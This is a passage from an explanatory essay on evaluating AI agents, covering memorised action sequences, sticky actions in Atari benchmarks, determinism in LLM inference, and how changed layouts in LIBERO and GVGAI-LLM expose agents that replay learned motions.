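In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) looked for the same habit within a single episode. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 either wrote out a full solution or played move by move, given the current position and all their earlier moves.

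The models did worse when they played move by move, failing at lower numbers of disks. They got stuck in loops. When they returned to an earlier position, they often repeated the moves they had made from it before. With eight disks, this happened about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random player, and found that the models became less like either as the number of disks grew. They conclude that a model sticks to a single course and succeeds if that course happens to match the solution.

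The loops are direct evidence of repetition, and strikingly, they persisted even when the prompt included the full history. The evidence for the general conclusion is weaker. Su and colleagues tested one game and two models, plus reasoning versions that only wrote out full solutions. They ran each setting once and did not vary the temperature, so their results don't show whether a second episode would have repeated the first.

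Training may be part of the cause. Developers usually start with a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, and *align* it by training it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own aligned version gave it most of the time. The base model also favoured 7, but much less. The bias remained when West and Potts accounted for differences that temperature could explain.

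The same pattern appeared in rock-paper-scissors when models sampled at a temperature of 1 played against a program that had access to their next-move probabilities. The larger base model lost 49% of the time, and Meta's aligned version lost 67% because its next move was almost certain in some rounds. Aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

They found that the models' choices spread out much more evenly when the models had to give ten numbers in a single reply, and that the aligned versions repeated numbers less often than they would by chance. An aligned model can avoid repeating itself when it can see its earlier answers. In separate runs, including repeated benchmark runs, it can't see them, so each run tends to start with the same favourite answer.

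Supplying the randomness from outside doesn't always help either. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tests models on a game in which two players each have seven horses of different speeds and secretly pick one to race in every round. Picking at random is an optimal strategy, and the software suggested a randomly chosen horse to the model each time. The stronger models tended to follow the suggestion when the prompt included an explanation that random play was optimal. The weaker ones mostly ignored it regardless of the prompt, and Yang describes them as deterministic. Yang measured only whether models followed the suggestions, but one of the weaker models, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, did keep playing its fastest horses early, game after game.

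### What changing the temperature can and can't do

Identical prompts often get different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of the variation to how servers group requests.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The model can therefore give possible next tokens slightly different scores for the same prompt, depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks.

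Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all of them. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built the same approach into it.

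Even an answer as short as a billiards shot in DeepPHY can contain a near tie. But rounding noise doesn't make repeated runs independent. If it lowered the correlation between runs, r, from 1 to 0.99, a hundred runs would provide only as much evidence as 1.01 independent runs.

Raising the temperature makes the runs differ. With the gap of 0.5 from the earlier example, a model at a temperature of 1 would make its most likely choice eight times in a row in about 2% of games, so it would rarely repeat a lucky sequence in full. A sharp drop in the score would suggest that the original result depended on that sequence.

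Raising the temperature makes the runs vary, but the task stays the same. In the variance formula, a thousand runs at a temperature of 1 from one billiards table shrink the within-layout term, σ_w²/(mk), but leave the between-layout term, σ_b²/m, unchanged because m is still 1. Only testing more layouts reduces that term. A higher temperature also changes the agent under test. If people will use the model at 0.1, some of the mistakes it makes at 1 are ones it would never make for them.

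### The case for deterministic tests

Keeping randomness out of a test is useful because another laboratory can check an exactly repeatable result, and a developer can replay a failed run to find the step where it went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab found that determinism can also help in training. In one reinforcement learning experiment, tiny numerical differences between the software that generated a model's answers and the software that trained on them caused training to collapse partway through unless the lab added a correction. When the two matched exactly, training ran smoothly without the correction.

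Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that agents need deterministic environments to be useful at all. Their example is an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If each step independently works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 53% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to 26%. People tolerate websites that shuffle their search results or return stale prices, but these faults make each step less dependable, so a long chain of automated actions is more likely to fail.

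This argument about the environments where agents work is reasonable, although it assumes that the agent never retries a failed step. It doesn't imply that a test should start from the same position every time. Ding and Wang separate consistency from correctness. Their measure of determinism is the chance that a step gives a correct result, so an environment that always returns the same wrong answer scores zero.

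They also have a formula for effective sample size that leads to the opposite conclusion from the one above. For an agent learning from n samples, they multiply n by the chance that each step is correct, so in a perfect environment every sample counts in full. The formula accounts for samples spoiled by bad responses but not for duplicates, so a thousand identical, correct samples would count as a thousand.

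Episodes can differ and still be reproducible, because a seed can fix a random shuffle. If a benchmark uses 100 different seeds and publishes the list, anyone can recreate all 100 layouts exactly. Yang's horse races, for example, generate their random suggestions from fixed seeds so that others can reproduce them.

A seed controls only the environment. If the provider updates the model, or server load changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the agent may act differently and the episode will take another course. Researchers who want an exact replay also need to save the model's replies, or run a fixed copy of the model whose output doesn't depend on how requests are batched. A fixed starting table doesn't prevent these changes in the model's behavior either, so it has no advantage over a list of seeds for exact replay.

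## Memorised action sequences in Atari games and the test of sticky actions

Researchers who trained agents on Atari games ran into the same problem years before DeepPHY. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a program play games made for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues proposed it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a test of general ability, in which one agent has to play dozens of games it was not specifically designed for. Early versions started every game in the same state and added no randomness, so an agent could do well by finding a good sequence of joystick moves and repeating it as an open-loop policy.

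### Why the games were predictable

Many of these games seem random to a person. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how programmers created this effect on a console that had no source of random numbers. A simple formula computed each number from the previous one, producing a sequence that looked random. The first number was fixed in the cartridge, so programmers advanced the sequence once per video frame, including during the title screen. People take slightly different times to press start, so each game began at a different point in the sequence. Other games used the player's moves as a source of randomness.

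The randomness in Atari games came from the player, so a program that starts on the same frame every time and makes the same moves also meets the same "random" enemies. On a real console, a reset can leave different values in memory, but ALE includes code that removes these differences.

### How the Brute works

The Brute is an algorithm that some of ALE's creators designed to exploit this. It stores all its experience in a tree whose root is the start of the game. Each node represents one exact history, meaning every action so far and every screen that followed. The procedure Machado and colleagues describe can be summarised in five steps.

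1. Play an episode. At first the tree is empty, so the Brute picks at random among the 18 possible combinations of joystick and button until the game ends.
2. Add the episode to the tree, with the points that each action earned. One try of an action from a given history is enough, because the result will always be the same.
3. Work backwards from the end of the episode and give each action a value, which is the points it earned plus the value of the best known action at the next node.
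4. In the next episode, take the action with the highest value at every node. This replays the best path found so far.
5. Very occasionally, take a random action instead. If it leads somewhere new, continue at random to the end of the game, then return to step 2.

In a deterministic game, the value of action a after history h is

q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b),

where r is the points earned, h′ is the history that results, and the maximum is over the possible next actions b. Actions that the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity. The value at the root is therefore the best total score that the Brute has reached so far, and the true maximum can only be higher.

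Suppose the Brute's first random episode in the shooting game earns four points. It replays that episode until a stray action at step 90 takes it off the path. If the random moves that follow bring the total to six, the values along the new path rise and the Brute follows that path from then on. If the total is only three, it goes back to the old path.

The Brute rarely takes a stray action. In the experimental settings that Machado and colleagues list, the chance of one is 0.005/log(n + 2) at a node the Brute has visited n times before, or about 0.5% after one visit and 0.07% after a thousand. (Their general description of the algorithm has a similar formula with rates about ten times higher.) Because the Brute passes through the opening moves in every episode, they soon become almost fixed, and most of the searching happens later in the episode. This narrow search works fairly well on Atari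 because a single move rarely matters much in most of the games.

The Brute uses the screen only to find its place in the tree. Nothing it learns from one history carries over to another, even if the two look almost the same. Once it has found a good path in a fixed game, it in effect replays the same sequence of actions.

As Machado and colleagues recount, a 2015 report by ALE's creators found that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The Brute did this without understanding any of the games, although the benchmark was meant to test general ability.

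### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted a small change that would stop this without making the games harder for agents that respond to what they see. Their solution was sticky actions. On every frame, there is a fixed probability ς (the Greek letter sigma, in the form used at the end of words) that the game ignores the agent's choice and repeats the action from the frame before. If a_t is the action the agent picks at time t, and A_t is the action the game carries out, then

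A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς,
A_t = A_(t−1) with probability ς.

When the agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the chance that it takes effect after a delay of exactly k frames is ς^k (1 − ς). (The paper's formula has ς and 1 − ς swapped by mistake.) At the recommended ς of 0.25, three quarters of new actions take effect at once and the average delay is a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second at 60 frames a second.

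A player who watches the screen can easily adjust to such a delay. But when the Brute fires a shot one frame late, the bullet may end up in a different place, and then the screen no longer matches anything in the tree. From then on, the Brute has no record of trying any action, so it plays at random. If it changes its action 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes take effect on time is 0.3%, and an episode in these experiments could contain up to 3,600 decisions.

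The comparison covered five games and two learning agents. DQN (deep Q-network) is a neural network that learns to estimate from screen images how many points each action will lead to. Sarsa is an older learning method, used here with a hand-designed description of the shapes on the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames. Its score is the average over its last 100 training episodes, averaged again over 24 training runs for the Brute and Sarsa and five for DQN. "Sticky" means ς = 0.25.

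| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, fixed | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

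On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in the fixed games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, while DQN lost 11% on Asterix and gained 2% on Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's performance fell substantially. That's broadly right, although Sarsa lost nearly a fifth of its score on the same two games, so sticky actions can also lower the score of an agent that responds to the screen.

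The Brute was weak on the other three games even without sticky actions. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the far side. Six of the 18 actions push the joystick up and six push it down, so random moves mostly cancel out, and the Brute probably had very few crossings to build on. A fixed game lets an agent memorise a good sequence, but the agent still has to find one first, so an agent that relies on memorisation can also score poorly.

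Two wins in five also looks modest next to 45 in 55, but the earlier comparison followed a different protocol.

### Disturbing an agent that has already learned

In that experiment, each agent trained from scratch with sticky actions switched on. The results show what each method can learn in a slightly unpredictable game, which isn't quite the same as how a trained agent performs when someone disturbs it. A language model playing billiards is already trained, so the second kind of test is more relevant to it, and Hausknecht and Stone had run one earlier.

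Hausknecht and Stone tested two neural networks that an evolutionary algorithm had trained to play Atari games. One had evolved in fully deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences. The other had evolved in games where a random action was inserted 0.5% of the time, and it scored lower in deterministic games but tolerated randomness better. They ran both networks on 61 games under three kinds of randomness, looking for one that would lower the memorising network's scores but not the other's.

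A random wait of up to 499 frames at the start changed the memorising agent's score on every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero anyway. But the wait also greatly lowered the other agent's scores. Random actions throughout the game sharply reduced the memorising agent's scores even at a rate of 0.5%. Repeating the last action at random hurt the memorising agent just as much and had very little effect on the other, so Hausknecht and Stone preferred this method, which is essentially what Machado and colleagues later called sticky actions. Each condition had only one evaluation per game, but the pattern held over the whole set of games.

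### Other ways to add randomness

By 2017, researchers were using several methods to discourage memorisation. Machado and colleagues compare these methods with sticky actions and say that an algorithm like the Brute can still work despite two of them, random waits and human starts. The entries below for random actions and frame skips follow from how the Brute works.

| Method | What it disturbs | Does the Brute survive? |
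|---|---|---|
| Initial no-ops: the game runs for a random number of frames before the agent may act | The moment when play begins | Yes |
| Human starts: play begins from a random point in a person's recorded game | The starting situation | Yes |
| Random action noise: the game sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one | Which action the game carries out, throughout the episode | It should fail |
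| Random frame skips: each action lasts for a random number of frames | How long each action lasts, throughout the episode | It should fail |
| Sticky actions | When a change of action takes effect, throughout the episode | No |

The Brute still works with the first two because the game is deterministic once play begins. With waits of 0 to 30 frames, a game can start in at most 31 ways. A single recording would fail on most of them, but the Brute can grow a separate branch for each one and use the screen to tell which it is on. This takes more practice, perhaps 31 times as much, but no change in method. Hausknecht and Stone's memorising agent did badly after a random wait because it had no chance to learn the new starts.

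The waits also affect some games more than others, and according to Machado and colleagues, they have no effect in Freeway. Thirty frames is only half a second, whereas Hausknecht and Stone, who found an effect in almost every game, allowed waits of more than eight seconds.

Human starts put the agent in much more varied situations, but someone has to choose the recordings, and scores from different starting points aren't comparable. For example, an agent can earn up to 21 points in a full game of Pong, but fewer if it takes over late in the game.

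Random action noise can be harsh on good players. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by hopping off the edge. An agent can guard against sticky actions by letting go of the joystick before it lands next to the edge, since the earlier hop is unlikely to repeat for long enough to carry it over. It can't guard against a random hop this way. Random frame skips are less harsh, but the agent can't react to anything that happens while an action is running.

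Some environments are unpredictable because the game keeps running while messages travel between it and the agent. This discourages memorisation, but results then depend on the speed of the hardware, and nobody else can reproduce them exactly. The randomness in sticky actions can be reproduced, because a seed fixes the random draws.

### What current versions do by default

Not all researchers adopted sticky actions, although ALE has included them since version 0.5.0, which came out in June 2015 according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*. Farama, which maintains ALE, still strongly encourages researchers to use them. Its *Environment Specifications* describe them as on by default with a probability of 0.25, the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls.

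Many researchers don't use that default because they access the games through other software. Since April 2025, ALE has registered two versions of each game with Gymnasium, a widely used toolkit that gives agents a common way to interact with environments. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, one version follows Machado and colleagues' advice and sets the sticky-action probability to 0.25, while the other, which the page describes as the most popular, sets it to zero. ALE's newer interface for running many games in parallel also sets it to zero and uses up to 30 initial no-ops instead, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*.

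Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of learning algorithms, also sets the probability of sticky actions to zero in its standard Atari set-up, as its *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* shows. The Atari environment described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* uses the same setting.

Tradition is part of the reason researchers leave sticky actions off. In the paper introducing *Dopamine*, a software framework that turned sticky actions on, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) listed the settings behind the published results of four well-known agents, including DQN. None of the four had used sticky actions, so researchers who want to compare a new agent with those results have a reason to leave them off too. Changing the settings can change which agent scores higher. On Seaquest, an agent called C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, but another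 called IQN led under Dopamine's. Several settings changed at once, so sticky actions may not be the whole reason.

*First return, then explore* (2020) presents a version of Go-Explore, an algorithm for games where rewards are hard to find. The paper notes that many recent papers still relied on no-ops, and it tests the algorithm with no-ops and sticky actions together.

### Why sticky actions miss a constant policy

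Sticky actions have no effect on a policy that always chooses the same action, c. At the first step there is no earlier action to repeat, so the game executes c. At any later step, the game executes either the agent's new choice, which is c, or the action it executed at the previous step. If that action was also c, the result is c either way. By induction, A_t = c at every step, whatever the value of ς.

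The game therefore receives the same actions as it would without stickiness, whether ς is 0.25 or 0.9. A deterministic game ends with the same score. If the game has randomness of its own, the chance of each score stays the same.

Implementations of sticky actions differ slightly at the first step. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* shows that Gymnasium's own tool clears its memory at the start of each episode, so the proof holds exactly. The corresponding tool in Stable-Baselines3 starts each episode as if the agent had just done nothing. With ς = 0.25, a constant policy then has a one-in-four chance of starting at least one frame late, which amounts to a very short random wait, and after that it runs undisturbed.

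When Hausknecht and Stone proposed the method, they wrote that repeating actions would have a randomising effect on all but the "most degenerate" policies. They added in a footnote that a policy that always chooses the same action would be unaffected. Leaving this limitation in a footnote was reasonable for Atari, where the concern was long memorised sequences with many changes of action.

Sticky actions can disturb an agent only when it changes its action. If a memorised sequence contains s changes, the whole sequence runs unaltered with probability (1 − ς)^s. At ς = 0.25, that is 75% for one change, 42% for three and 6% for ten. A sequence such as "move left for two seconds, then stand still and fire" would usually run unaltered.

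Random frame skips also fail to expose an agent that always chooses the same action, c, because the game receives c on every frame whether each action lasts two frames or four. The agent makes more or fewer decisions, but nothing on the screen changes unless the test limits the number of decisions instead of frames.

In DeepPHY's billiards task, sticky actions would penalise a player that plans each shot but not one that always plays the same shot. GPT-4o-mini, which used medium speed and top spin on every shot, would still score 100% because repeating its previous shot would change nothing. If a player works out a different shot for each position and needs eight shots to win, any of the last seven could be replaced by a repeat of the one before. At ς = 0.25, the chance that none of them is replaced is 13%.

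Sticky actions suit Atari games largely because the games are fast. A repeated action lasts only a fraction of a second and the player can correct for it, whereas in billiards it would replace an entire shot.

### What would disturb a constant policy

A tester has to change something other than the timing of the agent's choices to disturb a constant policy. A random wait at the start would disturb an agent that stands still and fires in the shooting game, because the aliens would be at a different point in their sideways march and their bullets would fall at different moments. The same wait would have no effect in billiards, because the balls lie still until somebody plays a shot.

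Random action noise works in both games. If the billiards software replaced one shot in ten with a random choice from the 27 available, about 44% of eight-shot games would be unchanged. In the rest, the balls would reach positions new to GPT-4o-mini, and its results from there would begin to show whether medium speed with top spin is a good shot in general. This noise handicaps every player, though, so a drop in GPT-4o-mini's score would mean little unless it were compared with the drop for a player that does respond to the table.

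A tester could also keep the policy's choice of shot but make the cue speed slightly random, as it is for human players. Collisions magnify small differences, so the same shots would soon leave the balls in different positions. This should lower the score of a policy that depends on one lucky chain of collisions much more than the score of one that chooses each shot from where the balls have stopped.

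With both methods, each game still begins from the original table, and the opening shots may play out much as before. Changing the starting layout tests the constant policy on new positions from the first shot, and the agent keeps full control of its actions.

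## What changing the layout reveals

Changing the layout tests whether an agent's behaviour still works in a different situation, whereas repeating a run tests only whether the agent gets the same result again. If the aliens in the shooting game start three cells further to the right, an agent playing a memorised sequence fires at empty cells, while an agent that moves under the nearest alien just moves further. An agent that stands still and fires may do as well as before, because the aliens still march back and forth across its line of fire. A tester could detect that strategy by putting a wall directly above the cannon to block its shots.

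A new layout therefore exposes a policy only if it breaks something the policy relies on.

### Shifts, new levels, new rules and secret tests

Shifting the objects slightly shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on their exact positions. Building new layouts under the same rules, with walls and enemies in different places, tests whether the agent can play the game or only one level of it. Changing the rules or rewards, for example by subtracting a point for each alien shot, tests whether the agent responds to the effects of its actions. An agent that fails this last test may still be good at the original game.

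Keeping the test layouts secret is a separate precaution from varying them, because developers can tune a model to any published layouts, however varied. Secrecy can't replace variety, since one lucky sequence could still earn a high score on a secret test with a single layout. If a program generates the layouts, testers can draw new seeds once the model is final and publish them after the test, so that developers can't see the layouts in advance and others can repeat the test.

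Researchers used generated levels to train and test game-playing agents before language-model agents existed. OpenAI's CoinRun, a platform game, let them train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others. Procgen extended this to 16 games, including CoinRun. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o on recorded Procgen games, comparing their choices with those of an expert agent. All the models did badly. The best result on any game came from OpenVLA, a robot model, which matched about 27% of the expert's actions on CoinRun. But the models never played the games, so the test couldn't show whether they would have finished a level by choosing different actions from the expert's.

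### Robot arms that reach for the old position

The most detailed tests of changed layouts use LIBERO, a simulated environment in which a robot arm handles household objects. The agents are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and move the arm. By 2025 many of them succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO episodes.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores mostly measure memory. LIBERO tests a model on the same tasks it trained on, and the objects' starting positions differ too little for a person to see. Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the background, then tested OpenVLA and two newer models, π0 and π0.5, with 50 episodes per task.

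Success fell sharply when the objects moved or the task changed. On one group of tasks, moving the objects reduced success to zero for OpenVLA and π0 and to 38% for π0.5. The paper's abstract describes a collapse to 0.0%, which is true of some combinations of model and test but not of π0.5 on these tasks. The drop also depended on how far the objects moved. OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 did not until about 0.4.

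How the models failed is more informative than their scores. In one task the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the bottle for a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle used to be. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. When they moved an object, even slightly, the arm tended to go to the old position.

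The random letters are the weakest evidence of the four. If a scene always came with the same instruction during training, continuing that task is a sensible guess. Reaching for the old position is much harder to explain unless the model has learned where the object usually is. Zhou and colleagues describe these as examples and don't count how often each happened.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) reports a broader comparison of ten models under seven kinds of change. This table gives the success rates (%) of five of the models under six of those changes.

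| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
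| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |

π0 still succeeded 70% of the time here with a changed object layout, but its success rate fell to zero when Zhou and colleagues moved objects. The results differ partly because the last column combines adding distracting objects with moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated these changes, the distractors barely affected five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target lowered success substantially. The two groups may also have moved objects by different distances, which matters because a model can fail completely when objects move more than 0.2 units.

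Fei and colleagues also changed the goal without changing the scene. With both items on the table, they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the arm reached for the original object. This is the clearest sign of a learned motion because no object had moved and the new task was no harder than the old one.

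The models evidently still need the camera images. When Fei and colleagues replaced every image with a black frame, success fell to nearly zero, whereas a true open-loop policy, which replays a fixed sequence of actions, would have carried on as before. The models may use the images to recognise a familiar scene and keep the arm on its usual path, without checking where the target is.

### Which changes would expose a replayed motion

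Recorded actions replayed blindly can still succeed after some changes to the environment, as Fei and colleagues showed when they produced extra training data. They replayed the actions from LIBERO's original demonstrations in environments with new camera angles, lighting, backgrounds, image noise or distracting objects, and kept the more than 20,000 runs that succeeded. They didn't include moved targets because they couldn't automatically generate reliable demonstrations for them.

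An arm that replayed a recorded motion without using camera images would pass most tests with new lighting or a new camera angle, because neither moves the object. It would usually fail if the object or the arm started somewhere else, or if the goal changed. A high score under new lighting therefore doesn't rule out a replayed motion, though a low score does show that the model's image processing is fragile.

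The effect of the extra training fits this. The training raised the overall LIBERO-Plus score of one OpenVLA-OFT version from 67.9% to 79.5%. On tasks with a moved camera, the score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but on tasks with the arm in a different starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training data included many new camera angles but no new starting poses.

Comparing a LIBERO-Plus score directly with an original LIBERO score exaggerates the effect of the changes. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that most of their models could solve, which left 10,030. The remaining tasks are harder partly because of this selection.

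### Cases where scores held up

Some 2026 models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that scores 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, about two points ahead of π0.5. When the arm starts in a different pose, the model succeeds 96.2% of the time, while none of the models that Fei and colleagues tested reached 50% on that part. A fixed motion from a new starting pose would end in the wrong place, so this is good evidence that the model corrects its movements as it goes. According to the paper, the method doesn't solve large rearrangements of the scene.

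A high score under purely visual changes is weaker evidence than one under layout changes, because a replayed motion could also succeed when only the noise, lighting or background changes. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026), for example, reports raising success from 91.4% to 93.7% on LIBERO-Plus tasks with these visual changes.

Newer models are still not robust to everything. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 22 disturbances, such as blurred images, typing errors in the instruction and delayed commands. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% with them. None of the disturbances moves the target, so these results measure tolerance of faults more than dependence on a layout.

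OpenVLA-OFT seems able to do without an instruction in a familiar scene, but a result in LIBERO-MOR suggests that such models don't ignore language entirely. Fei and colleagues had found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction. But when Chen, Li and colleagues added competing content to the instruction, the same type of model kept only 0.4% of its usual success.

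### Five layouts, five runs each

The Aliens results above come from GVGAI-LLM, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built on a library of 118 small video games. A short description language defines the rules and levels, so people or programs can add new ones. In the May 2026 version, all six games in the main comparison have five layouts with five runs on each, as in Aliens.

Llama-3.1-405b won 8% of its Aliens runs, or two of 25. Both wins came on the same layout, where it won two of five runs (40%). Its strategy may suit that layout, but two wins placed at random among the 25 runs would also fall on the same layout one time in six. More runs on that layout, or on similar ones, would show whether the strategy works better there.

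Li and colleagues ran the obvious statistical test and found that it could hardly ever succeed. Take the most extreme result on one layout, with one model winning all five runs and another losing all five. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten runs are the wins, and only two of them give a perfect split, so the probability of a split this extreme by chance is

p = 2/252 ≈ 0.008.

That would be convincing for a single comparison. But the benchmark allows 697 comparisons between pairs of models on individual layouts, so chance alone will produce some small p-values. The correction that Li and colleagues used sorts all the p-values and requires the k-th smallest to be at most 0.05 × k/697. Since the lowest possible value is 0.008, at least 111 of the 697 comparisons would have to be perfect splits for any to pass, and none passed.

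This doesn't make the models equal. Over all five Aliens layouts, o3-mini won 20 of 25 runs and GPT-4o-mini won two, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain if the runs are even roughly independent. The same caution applies to a null result in the paper about prompts. Llama-3.2-90b won none of its 25 Aliens games without a record of its past moves and 13 of 25 with one. Li and colleagues say to treat such differences as noise because no single layout passes the corrected test, but none could have passed with only five runs each.

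More runs on the same layouts would shrink the p-values but wouldn't show which model is better at Aliens in general. Testing that requires treating the layouts as the sample. If two models were equally good, the chance that one would beat the other on all five layouts is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so even that result would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard.

### Many layouts, one run each

An earlier part of the same study shows how little a repeat can add. GPT-4o-mini played 540 levels across all 118 games, twice each, and won 10.27% of the time. It won 63 levels at least once. If it had won each of those twice, its win rate would have been 11.7%, and if it had won each only once, 5.8%. The actual rate is much closer to 11.7%, so the second run usually just repeated the first. The test's variety came almost entirely from having 540 different levels.

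*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a more efficient design. It runs each robot model once on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks and compares two models by counting the tasks where only one succeeds. Any single result may be luck, but luck tends to cancel out across tasks. With moved cameras, one version of the new method succeeded on 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and failed on only nine where the baseline succeeded. For a version built on a different base model, the counts were 31 and 28. The first difference is far too large to be luck, but the second could easily be.

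For a fixed number of runs, testing more layouts is usually more informative than repeating the same ones, because repeats average out only the model's own randomness. Repeats are still useful for measuring how reliably an agent handles one particular situation, such as the single factory line where it will work. Repeating a few layouts a few times is also worthwhile to check how much the runs vary.

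A new seed may not produce a different game, so this is also worth checking. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write programs that play browser games by themselves, and ran each program on several seeds. They report the spread as well as the average, to separate programs that score reliably from ones that are occasionally lucky. The best program for Space Invaders averaged 167 points with a standard deviation of 103, so a single run would have been weak evidence of how well it plays.

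In Chrome Dino, a running game, programs from four different models each averaged exactly 46.0 points, with no variation between runs. They probably all crashed at the same early obstacle, in a part of the game that the seeds didn't change, rather than being equally skilled and perfectly consistent. The number of runs is also uncertain. Tong and colleagues report ten, but nearly all the published averages end in .0, .3 or .7, as averages of three whole numbers would.

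### When the new layouts are harder

A lower score on new layouts doesn't prove that the agent had memorised the old ones, because the new layouts may be harder. GVGAI-LLM, for example, includes two sets of levels for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. The rules are the same in both sets, but a program generated one and people designed the other. This table shows the percentage of games won.

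| Player | Generated levels | Levels designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 68 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 56 | 24 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 0 |
| sampleMCTS (search program) | 40 | 0 |
| olets (search program) | 24 | 0 |

The levels that people designed are harder than the generated ones, because they require longer plans and a wrong push does harm more often. Even the two search programs dropped to zero on them, and those programs work out their moves by simulating the game, without any remembered solutions. The first three rows alone are therefore not enough evidence that the language models had learned tricks for generated levels. Given how hard the human-designed levels are, DeepSeek-r3.2's 24% on them looks impressive.

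Testers can answer this objection by running other players on the same old and new layouts and comparing the drops in score. If an agent falls from 90% to 50% while people fall from 95% to 90%, difficulty explains only a small part of the agent's loss. People are a good reference for tasks they can do without training. Search programs are cheaper, but they may fail for reasons of their own, such as having only a fraction of a second to choose each move. Random players show whether the new layouts offer fewer lucky wins, unless they already score near zero on the old ones.

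A later success can also show that a changed task was fair. π0 succeeded only 6.6% of the time from new starting poses, which could have meant that many of those poses made the task impossible. *ΔWAM* reports 96.2% success on the same kind of change, so that explanation is very unlikely.

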